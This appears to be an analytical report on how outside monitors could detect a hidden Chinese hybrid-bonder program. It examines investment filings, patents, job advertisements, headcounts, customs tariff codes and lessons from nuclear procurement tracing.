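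The start-up's founding date is also misleading because the program is older than the company, perhaps by years. Soon after April 2025, Nuohe Jianwei bought an existing hybrid-bonder business, including its equipment, patents or other intangible assets, and research team. A monitor who estimated the program's progress from the registration date would have expected a prototype at best. The purchase helps explain how an eighteen-month-old firm could have repeat orders.

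### Qinghe Jingyuan

The financial news site 金融界 reports in *中微公司全资子公司中微临港拟不超3500万元增资青禾晶元，增资款将主要用于混合键合设备等研发* (2026) that AMEC announced in October that it would invest up to 35 million yuan more in Qinghe Jingyuan (青禾晶元), which makes bonders for both wafers and single chips. AMEC had led a funding round of about 500 million yuan in March 2026, and its chairman sits on Qinghe Jingyuan's board. The new investment would raise AMEC's stake to 7.07%. Qinghe Jingyuan planned to spend the money mainly on developing hybrid bonders and related equipment, finding customers and delivering machines.

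The state's part in this deal is hard to trace. In June 2026 AMEC sold 1.5 billion yuan of new shares in connection with its takeover of Hangzhou Zhonggui, a maker of wafer-polishing machines. Guotou Jixin bought 53.33% of them and a Shanghai state investor 40%, according to the TMTPost (钛媒体) article *中微公司：配募获大基金三期支持，战略收购杭州众硅圆满收官*. Through Guotou Jixin, Big Fund III put about 800 million yuan into AMEC, nearly twice what it had promised Piotech Jianke. Four months later AMEC put a much smaller sum into the bonder maker Qinghe Jingyuan. It might well have done so without the state's money, since it had been backing the company before the June share sale. The filings don't show whether the state wanted a bonder, a polishing machine or simply a stronger AMEC.

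Seventeen other investors joined AMEC in the October round, which valued Qinghe Jingyuan at about 7 billion yuan. That was roughly double the value of Piotech Jianke after its own round thirteen months earlier. Investor interest in hybrid bonding is strong enough to explain a new stake in a bonder maker without a government plan.

Deals like these also help a monitor track the other equipment in a packaging line. AMEC gained polishing machines through its takeover. In December 2025 Piotech announced that it would pay up to 270 million yuan for 16.4% of Xinfeng Precision, which makes machines that thin, edge-trim and dice wafers (*关于与关联方共同投资暨关联交易的公告*, 2025). A toolmaker that brings together bonding, thinning and dicing is probably preparing to supply whole lines, and a monitor could notice this without information about any particular factory.

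### City and provincial funds

Local governments also invest heavily. In July 2026, Shenzhen registered a 10 billion yuan fund for weak points in the chip supply chain, including equipment, and a high-tech zone in Wuhan announced four funds totalling 18 billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *China’s Semiconductor Sector Attracts Billions in Industrial Investment Funds* (2026). Part of the Wuhan money is for memory and advanced packaging. YMTC and XMC are both in Wuhan, so a bonder maker that opened an office there with local backing would deserve a closer look than one that did so in a city without a memory factory.

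Local money is also the least reliable sign of progress. Wuhan's government backed Hongxin, a chipmaker that intended to compete with TSMC and hired one of Taiwan's best-known semiconductor engineers. Construction started in early 2018. Lim reports that the firm closed in June 2021 without having produced a single chip commercially, after fraud and other malpractice left it with a large financial shortfall. The Big Fund has also had scandals, and in 2022 the national corruption watchdog announced an investigation of the fund's head. A monitor who assumed that every large commitment would lead to a working factory would have raised a false alarm over Hongxin for three years.

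### What a stake is evidence of

A named stake in a bonder maker is close to proof that a program exists, but in China nobody doubts that any more.

A stake is weaker evidence of progress. Guotou Jixin invested in Piotech Jianke after it had shipped tools, and Naura bought Nuohe Jianwei after repeat orders, but Hongxin attracted money without a product. The text accompanying a stake is often more useful than the amount. Piotech's list of products and customer types showed that the subsidiary had reached at least customer validation, which the 450 million yuan alone could not have shown.

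State shareholdings can also make the later signs less reliable. The first two Big Funds together own about 23% of YMTC, and the second owns almost 9% of CXMT, according to figures TrendForce collected from the Chinese press. A government with shares in both a toolmaker and a memory maker can press the memory maker to buy the toolmaker's machines. A repeat order between them is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that the machine works than one from a private customer.

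The filings provide almost no evidence about hidden capacity. If Guotou Jixin would have been just as likely to back Piotech Jianke whether or not China had a secret line, its backing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. Guotou Jixin's promised investments in Piotech Jianke and AMEC total 1.25 billion yuan, less than 2% of its capital. A monitor cannot treat the rest as suspicious, because it may be waiting for future deals or already invested in companies that nobody had to announce.

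### Why these deals became public

All three companies announced their bonder deals as related-party transactions, meaning deals between a listed firm and people or companies close to it. Exchanges require firms to disclose these deals so that insiders cannot secretly enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense.

The companies had to announce these deals under the rule on related-party transactions, which applies in any industry. Piotech's general manager ran an employee investment vehicle that owned part of the subsidiary. Piotech also needed shareholder approval because its related-party transactions over twelve months had exceeded both 30 million yuan and 1% of its assets. Naura's chairman sat on the selling fund's investment committee. AMEC's chairman sat on Qinghe Jingyuan's board, and funds connected with AMEC had already invested there. Without those ties, AMEC would probably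 not have announced its purchase of a half-percent stake for 35 million yuan.

The rule produces good evidence when it applies. Piotech's directors accepted legal responsibility for the accuracy of the filing, which included audited accounts, the appraiser's valuation and the subsidiary's ownership before and after the round. Lying in such a filing is riskier for a company than exaggerating at a trade fair. However, Piotech did not name the buyers, as many as six, to whom an existing shareholder was selling part of its stake, worth about 186 million yuan at the agreed valuation. Piotech also described its customers only by the kind of chip they made.

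### What an unlisted state firm can keep to itself

A government could avoid these disclosures by placing the work in an unlisted company that it owns outright. Such a company has no outside shareholders to inform or share price to protect. It need not announce funding rounds, publish audited accounts, or disclose its research spending, customers, orders or the stage its tools have reached. The state can fund it through a parent group's budget, a research grant or a loan from a state bank, none of which requires a named stake. The company would have to publish accounts if it sold bonds to the public, but it does not need to sell them.

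Such a program would still leave a trace in China's company register, which ordinarily shows a firm's name, address, line of business, registered capital and shareholders. Companies also file annual reports there, but they can choose whether to make their revenue, profit, assets and number of employees public. The register can reveal a company before a stock exchange announcement does. Nuohe Jianwei's entry dates from April 2025, eighteen months before Naura's announcement, and its Chinese name contains the character for "bond". A monitor would do better to search by owner than by name, since a company trying to hide its work would choose a less revealing name.

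The state could remove even that trace by running the project as a department of an existing company or research institute, which would leave no new firm to register, and by classifying the work. Chinese rules let listed companies withhold state secrets from their filings, and they require official approval before any company publishes secret information in the register.

Moving an existing program out of sight would be harder than starting a hidden one. If Piotech sold its bonder subsidiary to an unlisted state group, it would probably have to tell its shareholders, who would want to know why it was giving up a business so many others were trying to invest in. Companies also sell subsidiaries for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of cash, but a sale to an unlisted state group would be much rarer than another funding round. Under an agreement, it would justify asking where the engineers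 and machines had gone.

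## Patents and recruitment

A toolmaker that publishes no accounts still has to invent its machine and hire people to build it. Both activities leave records and begin well before there is anything to sell. A patent application describes the machine in detail but normally stays confidential for 18 months, while a job advertisement is public immediately but may reveal little about the machine.

### The publication clock

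A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years, in exchange for disclosing how it works. Most patent offices publish an application about 18 months after the first filing, even if they have not yet decided whether to grant it. The 18 months begin with the first filing in any country, so a company that files in China and then in the United States a few months later does not get a second 18 months. *Samsung, Hanwha Semitek Team Up on First-Ever SMT Patent Filings* (PatenTrip, 2025) describes an ordinary case. The two Korean firms applied for a patent on chip-mounting equipment on January 25, 2024, and the application became public on August 1, 2025, a week after the 18 months ended.

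Chinese applicants can shorten the wait by asking the patent office to publish early, which many do because it lets the full examination start sooner. They can also apply for a utility model, a cheaper right that lasts ten years and covers only the shape or structure of a product. The office checks these applications lightly and publishes them when it grants them, often within a year. A utility model cannot protect a process, so one about bonding has to describe hardware.

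The 18 months are only part of the delay, because engineers may work on a machine for years before they have an invention worth filing. A company has to file before it discloses the invention in public, since disclosure usually destroys the right to a patent. But it can file the day before a trade fair, and the patent may then come out a year and a half after the machine.

### Secret patents

China handles some inventions outside the public system. A separate defence patent office examines those with military uses and circulates them only to approved readers. The ordinary patent office can also classify an application that touches on national security or other major state interests. When it grants such a patent, it announces only the number, the filing date and the grant date. An outsider could count these announcements but could not tell which, if any, cover chip-packaging equipment such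 as bonders.

Chinese toolmakers currently want customers to know about their bonders, so the government has little reason to classify them, though it might under an agreement. Classification would let it settle who owns an invention and reward the engineers without publishing anything. A toolmaker could also choose not to file for a patent.

### Searching by class, applicant and inventor

Patent offices sort applications by subject under the International Patent Classification. Group H01L 21/67 covers equipment for handling chips and wafers during manufacture, and H01L 21/68 covers equipment for positioning or aligning them. An analyst would probably start by searching these two groups and words such as "bonding" and "alignment".

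A search of a toolmaker's patents can reveal its specialty. IPqwery's *Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (Group) Co., Ltd*, a profile of a Chinese maker of lithography machines, lists 250 patents and applications, 124 of them under a single heading for exposure equipment. A firm with half its patents on bond heads and alignment stages would be just as easy to recognise. However, the profile covers only American and international filings, and only 19 of its records date from 2021 or later. The firm may have stopped filing abroad but kept inventing, so a monitor also has to search the Chinese database in Chinese.

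Patent classes are an unreliable filter. *Wafer bonding apparatus and method* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes equipment that uses a beam of light to locate alignment marks on two wafers. *Device and Method for Wafer Bonding Alignment* (2023) describes a device that does much the same job with a mirror between the wafers. The 2023 device is classed under H01L 21/68, as expected, but the American record for the 2024 apparatus puts it under H01L 23/00, which covers details of finished chips. A monitor who searched only the equipment groups would have missed the 2024 apparatus.

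Searching by applicant can also miss relevant patents. The registered name of Piotech Jianke begins with 拓荆键科 and that of its parent with 拓荆科技, so an exact search for the parent would miss any patent in the subsidiary's name. Nuohe Jianwei started by buying an existing bonder business, so its earliest relevant patents may still be in another company's name.

Inventors' names can connect such records, because engineers keep their names when they change employers. But the patent by Chen and colleagues lists a Yang Liu, and thousands of Chinese engineers must share that name in its English spelling. Searching in Chinese characters narrows the results, as does searching for two or three co-inventors together. Some names may still be missing, because Chinese inventors can ask the patent office not to publish them.

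### Process patents and machine patents

A patent on a bonding machine, which covers the parts that hold, move, align, heat and press the chips, is much better evidence of toolmaking than a patent on the bonding process. A process patent covers how to treat the wafers, including how to activate a surface, which barrier stops copper from spreading, and how long to apply pressure. A chipmaker can do all of that on a machine it has bought.

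*Bonding device and bonding method implemented by the bonding device*, an application published in China, is a clear example of a machine patent. It describes a carrier for the substrate, a laser, and a tool that picks up a die and presses it down while letting the laser beam through to heat it. Optics between the laser and the tool reshape the beam, with one setting for preheating. A company that only uses bonders it bought would not need to patent this arrangement. Foreign toolmakers also file in China, so a monitor has to check who the applicant is before counting such a patent as evidence of a Chinese program.

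Chipmakers patent machines as well. Chen and colleagues assigned their patent on a wafer-bonding apparatus to YMTC, which makes memory and does not sell bonders. Taiwan's TSMC has a large portfolio of patents on hybrid-bonding equipment, according to a Korean government-backed survey described in TrendForce's *South Korea’s HBM Lead Reportedly Under Strain* (2025). Engineers who use a bonder every day think of ways to improve it, and their employer may patent an improvement and leave the supplier to build it.

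One patent on an alignment system is weak evidence that a chipmaker is building its own bonder. A series of patents from the same inventors on the stage, bond head, heater and control software would be much stronger evidence. So would any machine patent from a company or institute that has no bonding line to improve.

### What the patent surveys count

The most detailed public survey is *Hybrid Bonding Patent Landscape Analysis* (Baron, 2024), from the French patent consultancy Knowmade. Analysts searched a patent database, sorted the results by hand, and kept more than 5,800 patents and applications published worldwide up to January 2024. These covered about 1,600 separate inventions, since many were filings for the same invention in different countries. The analysts marked each invention as a process, a piece of equipment or a bonded structure, and put some in more than one category.

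Knowmade's *YMTC's Hybrid Bonding Patents* (2025) reports that YMTC published 119 hybrid-bonding patents between 2017 and January 2024, compared with 83 for Samsung and 11 for SK hynix up to about the same date. Most patents in the field cover bonded structures and devices. Knowmade names Applied Materials and Resonac, neither of which is Chinese, as the recent entrants among equipment and material suppliers. The report's summary gives no count for Chinese toolmakers, although Piotech had a bonder in customer validation by April 2023.

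A monitor could get closer to that number by buying Knowmade's full report for 4,990 euros. It comes with a spreadsheet that lists every invention by owner and category, so filtering for Chinese owners and equipment would take minutes. The spreadsheet omits the TC bonders used for today's HBM, because the survey covers only bonding without solder.

The survey's data are also older than its January 2024 cutoff suggests. Because of the 18-month publication delay, patents published by then give a complete picture only of applications first filed by about July 2022. In December 2026 that picture is well over four years old, longer than Piotech took to go from founding its bonder subsidiary to testing a machine with a customer.

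In the survey that TrendForce describes, the Korea Institute of Intellectual Property Promotion ranks companies by their highly rated US patents. TSMC comes first, followed by Samsung, Micron and IBM. The institute also calls China a rising force in hybrid bonding and credits YMTC with many basic patents. But a Chinese toolmaker that sells only at home has no reason to pay for patents abroad, so it would not appear in a ranking based on US patents. Even YMTC, which has a large international portfolio, filed most of its patents on bonding methods only in China, according to Knowmade.

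Patent totals don't reliably show which companies can stack memory or build bonders. SK hynix can lead the HBM market with only 11 hybrid-bonding patents because its stacks still use bumps. Asia Business Daily reports that Hanmi, a toolmaker that sells bonders, has 150 patents on HBM equipment, including pending ones. YMTC doesn't sell bonders, but its total of 119 is not far below Hanmi's.

Patents can still appear before the product does. YMTC's began in 2017, a year or two before it introduced flash memory made with hybrid bonding. Knowmade dates CXMT's entry into the field to the three years before September 2024, so a monitor could have known of CXMT's interest in hybrid bonding at least two years before it was ready to make HBM3E in small quantities. Those patents would have suggested the wrong technology, though, since HBM3E doesn't need hybrid bonding.

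### Piotech Jianke's dates

Piotech Jianke is an example of how much warning patents might have given. Knowmade's published summaries don't include a date for the company's first bonder patent, but the 18-month rule can be used to calculate when a patent filed on any given date would have become public.

Piotech (拓荆科技) founded the subsidiary on September 30, 2020. In July 2021, a newspaper report on Piotech's listing application described three lines of deposition machines but no bonder. The company's annual-report summary of April 18, 2023 (拓荆科技, 2023) listed a wafer-to-wafer bonder, the Dione 300, and a machine called Pollux that cleans and activates surfaces before bonding, both still in validation. *2024年年度报告摘要* (拓荆科技, 2025), the summary for 2024, adds a die-to-wafer hybrid bonder, the kind that HBM would need.

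The table measures warning back from September 12, 2025, when 拓荆科技 announced the subsidiary's fundraising. By then the subsidiary's tools had reached memory makers.

| Date | What an outsider could have seen | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2020 | The founding of the subsidiary | 59 months |
| March 30, 2022 | A patent filed on the founding day, with the normal delay | 41 months |
| March 30, 2023 | A patent filed one year after founding, with the normal delay | 29 months |
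| April 18, 2023 | Wafer-to-wafer bonder in validation | 29 months |
| April 2025 | Die-to-wafer bonder in the product range | 5 months |

Patents would have revealed the bonder to investors before the company's own announcement only if Piotech Jianke filed them before about October 18, 2021, or asked for early publication. For the die-to-wafer machine, the corresponding filing cutoff is October 2023. Patents filed later could still have shown how the machines worked, which the annual reports do not explain.

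The date of the first order is less certain. Piotech Jianke's 2024 revenue means that customers had ordered some of its tools by the end of that year, at most 20 months after the April 2023 summary. The first order may well have come much earlier.

Naura's annual report for 2024 (北方华创, *2024年年度报告*, 2025), published in April 2025, lists etching, deposition, heat-treatment, wet-processing and ion-implantation machines as its main chipmaking equipment, but no bonder. Naura launched its die-to-wafer bonder eleven months later. Any patents on the machine filed before September 2024 would have become public before the launch, but a monitor who relied on the annual report alone would have had no reason to expect it.

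### Inflated counts and missing patents

Patent totals for a large toolmaker are almost useless for detecting one new machine. In the same report, 北方华创 (Naura) cites more than 1,300 new applications for 2024 and more than 9,200 over its history. If 26 of the 2024 applications had come from bonder development, they would have been about 2% of that year's total, far less than the total normally varies from year to year. A monitor has to read the patents, or at least sort them by class.

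Chinese companies also have reasons to file patents that are unrelated to building a working machine. A firm with official high-technology status pays 15% corporate tax instead of 25%, and it needs patents or similar rights to qualify. Local governments also paid companies to file patents for years, until Beijing began to phase out the subsidies. A jump in utility models with narrow claims may reflect these incentives more than engineering progress. Counting inventions instead of documents removes some of the inflation, since each invention in Baron's survey accounts for an average of 3.6 documents.

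Companies also file patents to gain bargaining power. 北方华创 reports that it is negotiating with well-known international companies to cross-license patents, so that each side can use the other's. YMTC licensed basic hybrid-bonding patents from an American company early on and then built its own portfolio. According to Korean press reports that Knowmade cites, Samsung has since arranged to license YMTC's patents for its next flash memory. A company in YMTC's position might file many patents in a field just to collect fees or avoid lawsuits.

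A rival can take a bonder apart and copy it, so its maker has good reason to patent the mechanism. The exact temperatures, pressures and cleaning steps that produce a good joint are easier to keep secret, so a company may prefer not to publish them. Patents therefore probably reveal more about how a Chinese bonder is built than about how well it bonds.

A detailed machine patent from an organisation with no declared bonder business would deserve more attention than any rise in patent totals. The organisation could be an unlisted state firm or a university group with unusually close ties to one.

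### What recruitment can reveal

Recruits can bring knowledge that patents leave out. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, describe how CXMT started from the technology of Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. A patent-licensing company bought roughly 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications for about 30 million euros and later licensed a large set of them to CXMT. CXMT's leaders have also claimed to have 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. But CXMT still needed Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led Qimonda's early development work, to advise which design choices to keep and how to turn a laboratory design into volume production.

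A bonder maker would also need experienced engineers. Someone who has spent ten years at an established supplier knows why a bond head drifts when it warms up and which tests catch the problem. So two or three such engineers joining a small Chinese firm may be a better sign of progress than fifty new patents.

Job advertisements can give a monitor four kinds of information. The requirements show which skills the employer lacks, the place of work suggests a site, the number of openings indicates scale, and the date shows when the need arose. The type of job can also hint at the stage of the program:

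| Job | What it may mean | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of precision stages or machine vision | Work on a new machine has begun | Lithography, inspection and display equipment need the same skills |
| Bonding process engineer | A prototype exists or will soon | A chipmaker wants to run a bonder it has bought |
| Assembly and test technicians | The toolmaker expects to build machines in batches | Its other products are selling well |
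| Service engineer near a memory factory | Machines are at the factory or on their way | The factory uses the firm's other tools |

A posting for a service job in Hefei, where CXMT has its main site, or in Wuhan, where YMTC and XMC are based, would be more informative than another posting for a research job in a toolmaker's home city. It would also appear much later, when a machine is about to reach a customer or has already arrived.

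Job advertisements for equipment engineers can be misleading signs of toolmaking, because equipment engineers at a memory maker often choose, adjust and repair machines from outside suppliers. Wang and colleagues report that CXMT has recruited top engineers from Taiwan in both equipment and process development. A monitor who counted all the equipment engineers as toolmakers would greatly overestimate how much of its own equipment CXMT builds.

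Academic papers and recruitment notices for researchers can reveal work at institutes that have nothing to sell. In *晶圆键合台温度均匀性提升研究* (2024), Xu (徐星宇), Li (李早阳) and colleagues studied why the heated plates of a wafer bonder warm unevenly. They found that the heating wires were wound off-centre, and that rotating the upper plate by 50 degrees let the hot and cool areas offset each other, which cut temperature variation across the plate from 3.2% to 1.3%. Three of the nine researchers work at an institute in Taiyuan that belongs to the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group.

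The machine in that study handled 200-millimetre wafers, whereas memory makers use 300-millimetre ones, so the paper is not evidence of an HBM bonder. A monitor can still search patents, conference programmes and later papers for the three names on it. If the same people began publishing on larger wafers or die placement, the institute would deserve a closer look.

Professional profiles help trace individual engineers' moves, though Chinese engineers mostly use domestic networks such as Maimai, where outsiders see only part of the membership. Because people write their own profiles, they may also claim to have led a bonding project they only spent six months near, or leave out a job on a sensitive project.

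### Headcounts

Chinese companies can hide their total number of employees in their annual reports to the company register, but the social insurance section usually shows how many people they enrol, and commercial databases republish the figure. A new company that goes from 5 insured employees to 80 in a year is clearly doing more than holding patents.

A company's headcount figure can take as long to appear as a patent. Companies have until the end of June to report on the previous year. An engineer who joined in January 2026 would first be counted in the year-end figure for 2026, which might not appear until June 2027, almost 18 months after the hire.

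Headcounts are most informative for a company with a single product. 东吴证券 (2023), a Chinese broker, put Piotech's workforce at about 677 in mid-2022, when the company was developing deposition machines as well as its bonder. If 40 of them had worked on bonding, they would have been 6% of the workforce, and a monitor could not have distinguished them from the rest. The broker also reports that Piotech planned to award shares to 513 employees that October. A plan that broad shows that the company was trying to keep its staff, but it doesn't show which machine they were building.

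### How often hiring data would mislead

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for finding chip toolmakers through job data, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. Suppose 2,000 Chinese employers advertise for precision-machinery engineers and 10 of them are developing bonders. Software that reads the advertisements might find 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 2% of the others, producing a list of 49 employers, 40 of them wrong. Being on the list would be weak evidence that a particular company is developing bonders, but the list would be a useful start because a few analysts could check all 49 employers by hand in a week or two.

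Ordinary business explains much of the hiring that a monitor would find. PatenTrip reports that Hanwha Semitech set up a development centre for advanced packaging equipment in May 2025 and greatly expanded its technical staff, and that its plans included hybrid bonding. The company had just won 42 billion won of business in TC bonders. Similar growth at a Chinese toolmaker would be as consistent with strong orders as with a state program. Companies sometimes advertise jobs they have no immediate plan to fill, either to collect applications or to look successful before a stock market listing.

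A state can hide who the engineers work for by putting them on another organisation's payroll. A labour agency can hire them and lend them to the project, a university can employ them as researchers, or an affiliate with an inconspicuous name and a different line of business can take them on. Social-insurance records would then show staff growth at that organisation and none at the toolmaker.

Engineers' departures from their old employers are harder to hide than their arrival at a state program. If ten engineers have appeared together on one firm's bonder patents, and each independently has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that five or more leave is about 1%. A monitor who followed 100 such teams should still expect one group departure of this size a year by chance alone, and probably several, because colleagues often leave together for a start-up. Such a departure would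 be more suspicious if the engineers did not reappear anywhere.

Criminal cases sometimes provide better evidence of engineers moving between companies than job sites do. Prosecutors in South Korea have accused former Samsung staff of passing technology to CXMT, which has reportedly employed dozens of South Korean engineers, according to Wang and colleagues. Prosecutors can obtain messages, travel records and testimony that outside monitors would not see. But they usually act after the knowledge has left the company, and they look for stolen secrets, so they may never investigate an engineer who broke no law.

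### Which sign comes first, and which is cheaper to suppress

Recruitment usually becomes visible before patents do. Hanwha Semitech's expansion was public in May 2025, whereas a patent application the new staff filed on their first day could have stayed confidential until November 2026. But a very small existing team, such as a handful of engineers inside a large toolmaker, may file patents before the company needs to hire anyone.

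The state gives up less by suppressing patents. Patents keep competitors from copying an invention, and a state toolmaker with a guaranteed state customer has little need for that. Its engineers might lose some credit towards promotion, but the state could compensate them in other ways. The state also gives up little by suppressing job advertisements, but the project still needs people. It would have to approach them privately, transfer them from other work or attract them from abroad, perhaps with the aliases and signing bonuses that China's secret lithography program used. Former colleagues may notice them leaving, and people who turn down offers will still know about the recruitment.

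Monitors would also be slow to notice that a company had stopped filing patents. If a toolmaker filed its last bonder patent in January 2027, the record would look normal until about July 2028 because its applications would continue to appear. Its job advertisements would disappear within weeks, so a monitor could start asking why while past applicants were still easy to find.

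## Imports of components

A new toolmaker rarely makes every part of its machine. Even with experienced engineers, it may have to buy its most precise parts from Japan, Europe or the United States, and those purchases pass through customs even if the company publishes no accounts. The purchases also happen early, because a toolmaker needs one set of parts to finish a prototype and dozens before it can deliver machines in batches.

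### Five parts and their tariff codes

Customs officers classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of about 5,000 product groups. Chipmaking machines have their own heading, 8486, according to *Harmonized System*, the online version of the list from the World Customs Organization (WCO). Subheading 8486.10 covers machines for making wafers, 8486.20 covers machines for making chips, 8486.30 covers machines for making flat screens, 8486.40 covers a mixed group, and 8486.90 covers parts and accessories. The next edition of the list will replace the current one on January 1, 2028, according to the WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*.

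A finished bonder most likely belongs in the mixed group, 8486.40. That group includes machines for assembling chips, according to the official notes in BAZG's *Nuclear reactors, boilers, machinery and mechanical appliances; parts thereof* (2022), a Swiss customs document. The parts of a bonder fall under several headings. A part designed mainly for chipmaking machines goes under 8486.90 unless it has its own heading. A digital camera has its own heading, so it is classified as a camera even if the buyer plans to install it in a bonder. Measuring devices belong to another chapter, as U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the CHIPSCANNER 150 Two-HS from Germany* explains.

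| Part | Its job in a bonder | Likely code | What else travels under that code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision stage | Moves the wafer or die into position | 8486.40 if built to handle wafers | Wafer robots and loaders |
| Position encoder | Measures where the stage is | 9031.80 or 8543 | Instruments and electrical devices for any industry |
| Heated bond head | Holds, heats and presses the die | 8486.90 | Parts for any machine that makes chips, solar cells or screens |
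| Alignment camera | Finds the alignment marks | 8525 | Digital cameras of every kind |
| Force sensor | Measures the pressure on the die | Probably 9031.80 | Other measuring instruments |

These codes are not certain, because officials have classified similar parts differently. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of Custom Precision Positioning Stages from Switzerland* (2013) assigned stages that position 300-millimetre wafers under an electron beam to 8486.40. In 2002 the agency had assigned stages for use with several kinds of beam instrument to 9033, a general heading for instrument parts. The Swiss stages also contained motors and encoders, so a toolmaker that buys complete stages leaves no separate record of the encoders.

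### From a customs declaration to a statistic

When a part enters China, the importer declares its code, value, quantity and country of origin. Customs adds up the declarations under each code and publishes monthly totals by country, without company names. Chinese statistics use finer, eight-digit codes, which let analysts separate etching machines from deposition machines, but most parts are still grouped together.

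Monthly totals vary a great deal. Reportify's *China Semicap Imports Tracker* (2025) puts China's imports of chipmaking equipment at $7.1 billion in September 2025, about $2.9 billion (68%) more than in August.

Exporting countries usually keep their own records of trade with China, which China cannot edit. If Chinese customs left a category of parts out of its published figures, the totals from Japan and Germany would still include it. David and Stewart (2024), in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, compared the two sets of records for 2023. China reported $42.5 billion of imports, and the exporting countries reported $42.3 billion. Both sides reported $11.1 billion for Japan. Singapore reported $9.0 billion of exports to China, but China reported only $6.9 billion of imports from Singapore. Hong Kong also reported much higher exports to China than China recorded.

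David and Stewart attribute these gaps to re-exports. If a distributor in Singapore resells an American machine to China, Singapore may count it as an export to China while China counts it as an import from the United States. A gap of $2.1 billion is therefore not evidence of smuggling, though it could easily hide a small illicit trade.

Shipment records are more detailed, since a bill of lading, the document that accompanies a cargo, names the sender and the recipient. Vendors sell large collections of them. Coverage varies by country and is often limited to sea freight, while small, expensive parts tend to go by air. The records also contain odd entries. TradeInt's *China Export Data for Semiconductor Equipment Parts Under HS Code 848690*, a vendor's page, lists a garment company among the firms in its records, probably because somebody entered the wrong code.

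Export-licence records contain the most information about each item because exporters must state its specifications, end user and purpose to get a licence. Governments keep most of these files confidential, and the records cover only controlled goods, so an ordinary encoder may never need a licence. Applicants can also lie. But a refused application is useful evidence because it reveals an attempted purchase that import figures don't include.

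### Why a code does not reveal a use

An encoder measures how far part of a machine has moved by reading a fine scale. Bonders need very good ones, but so do machine tools, microscopes and printing presses.

The tariff codes make no such distinctions. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of Encoders from Japan* (2005) covers two encoders for a plastic-moulding machine. The importer proposed 9031.80, for measuring instruments not listed elsewhere, but the agency chose 8543, for electrical devices not listed elsewhere. The agency's earlier ruling, *The tariff classification of linear position transducers from Russia* (1992), had put encoders with glass scales under 9031.80. Anyone tracking encoder imports would have to watch both codes, and both are catch-all categories.

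Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, estimated how much a code reveals about nuclear use by multiplying two probabilities. Adapted to bonders, their formula becomes:

*P(bonder | code) = P(bonder | precise encoder) × P(precise encoder | code)*

Suppose precise encoders make up 5% of the trade under a customs code, and 1% of those encoders go into bonders. Then only 0.05% of the trade under that code consists of encoders for bonders.

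Versino and colleagues asked trade-control and nuclear specialists to estimate the order of magnitude of each factor. The atlas includes only 17 commodities. The specialists rated uranium ore highest for nuclear relevance and gave low ratings to nickel powder and tungsten articles, which have many civilian uses. Encoders and cameras would probably rate even lower as signs of a bonder program.

### The parts for 5 and for 44 bonders

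A hidden line might need 5 good bonders or 44 poor ones. If each contained $500,000 of imported parts, which is 40% of the lower price estimate for an advanced TC bonder, the parts would cost $2.5 million for 5 machines and $22 million for 44.

TradeInt's *China Import Data for Semiconductor Manufacturing Machines Under HS Code 8486* puts China's 2025 imports under the whole heading at $49.7 billion. Parts were among the ten largest product lines in David and Stewart's 2023 data. Assuming parts made up 5% of the 2025 total, imports under the parts subheading would have been about $2.5 billion.

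| Comparison | 5 bonders | 44 bonders |
|---|---|---|
| Imported parts | $2.5 million | $22 million |
| Share of all 2025 imports under 8486 | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| Share of an assumed $2.5 billion in parts | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Share of the increase from August to September 2025 | 0.09% | 0.8% |

Neither purchase could be detected from national totals. Even with $2 million of imported parts in each machine, 44 bonders would account for less than 0.2% of imports under the heading, and published estimates of the total differ by more than that. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) puts the year's imports at $51.1 billion, $1.4 billion above TradeInt's figure, probably because it covers a somewhat different set of codes.

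The table also makes these imports look easier to detect than they are, because it assumes that all of them are classified under 8486. Encoders and cameras would fall under other codes, among far larger flows of unrelated goods. Code 8486.90 also covers parts for solar-cell machines, and China makes more of those machines than any other country. If Maxwell, which works on both solar equipment and bonders, imported a heater, a monitor could not tell from the code whether it was for a solar machine or a bonder.

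Searching by province would work better. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) tracks equipment imports by region and finds them increasingly concentrated in major chipmaking locations such as Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. If a province with little chip industry normally imported $50 million of chip-tool parts a year, another $22 million would be a 44% increase, which an analyst should notice. The parts for five bonders would add only 5%. A careful buyer would hide the increase among Shanghai's larger imports by having the parts delivered there and then moving them by road.

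### What investigators of nuclear procurement found

*Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes probably the closest precedent for this kind of search. Over two years, two American nonprofits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS, searched public shipment records for companies that secretly buy equipment for nuclear weapons programs. Searching by product code was of little use for finding new suspects because the codes were too broad.

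The analysts did better when they started with known buyers in a country, identified those buyers' foreign suppliers, and then looked for the suppliers' other customers in the same country. For Pakistan, they searched about 36,000 shipments, starting from 55 organisations that the American or Japanese government had named, and identified 3,080 more entities of concern. During the research, the United States added at least six of these to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence.

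Six out of 3,080 is about one in 500. The true hit rate could be much higher, because governments don't sanction every front company they know about, but a list that long still takes a lot of sorting before anyone can act on it.

The project also tested machine learning. One model compared addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names, so it could recognise a known buyer whose name was spelled differently. It found up to twice as many shipments by known buyers as a conventional search. It flagged 46 of the 6,179 new shipments in one week's batch. Analysts checked the 46 in about an hour and found two false positives. The model was poor at finding companies that nobody suspected yet.

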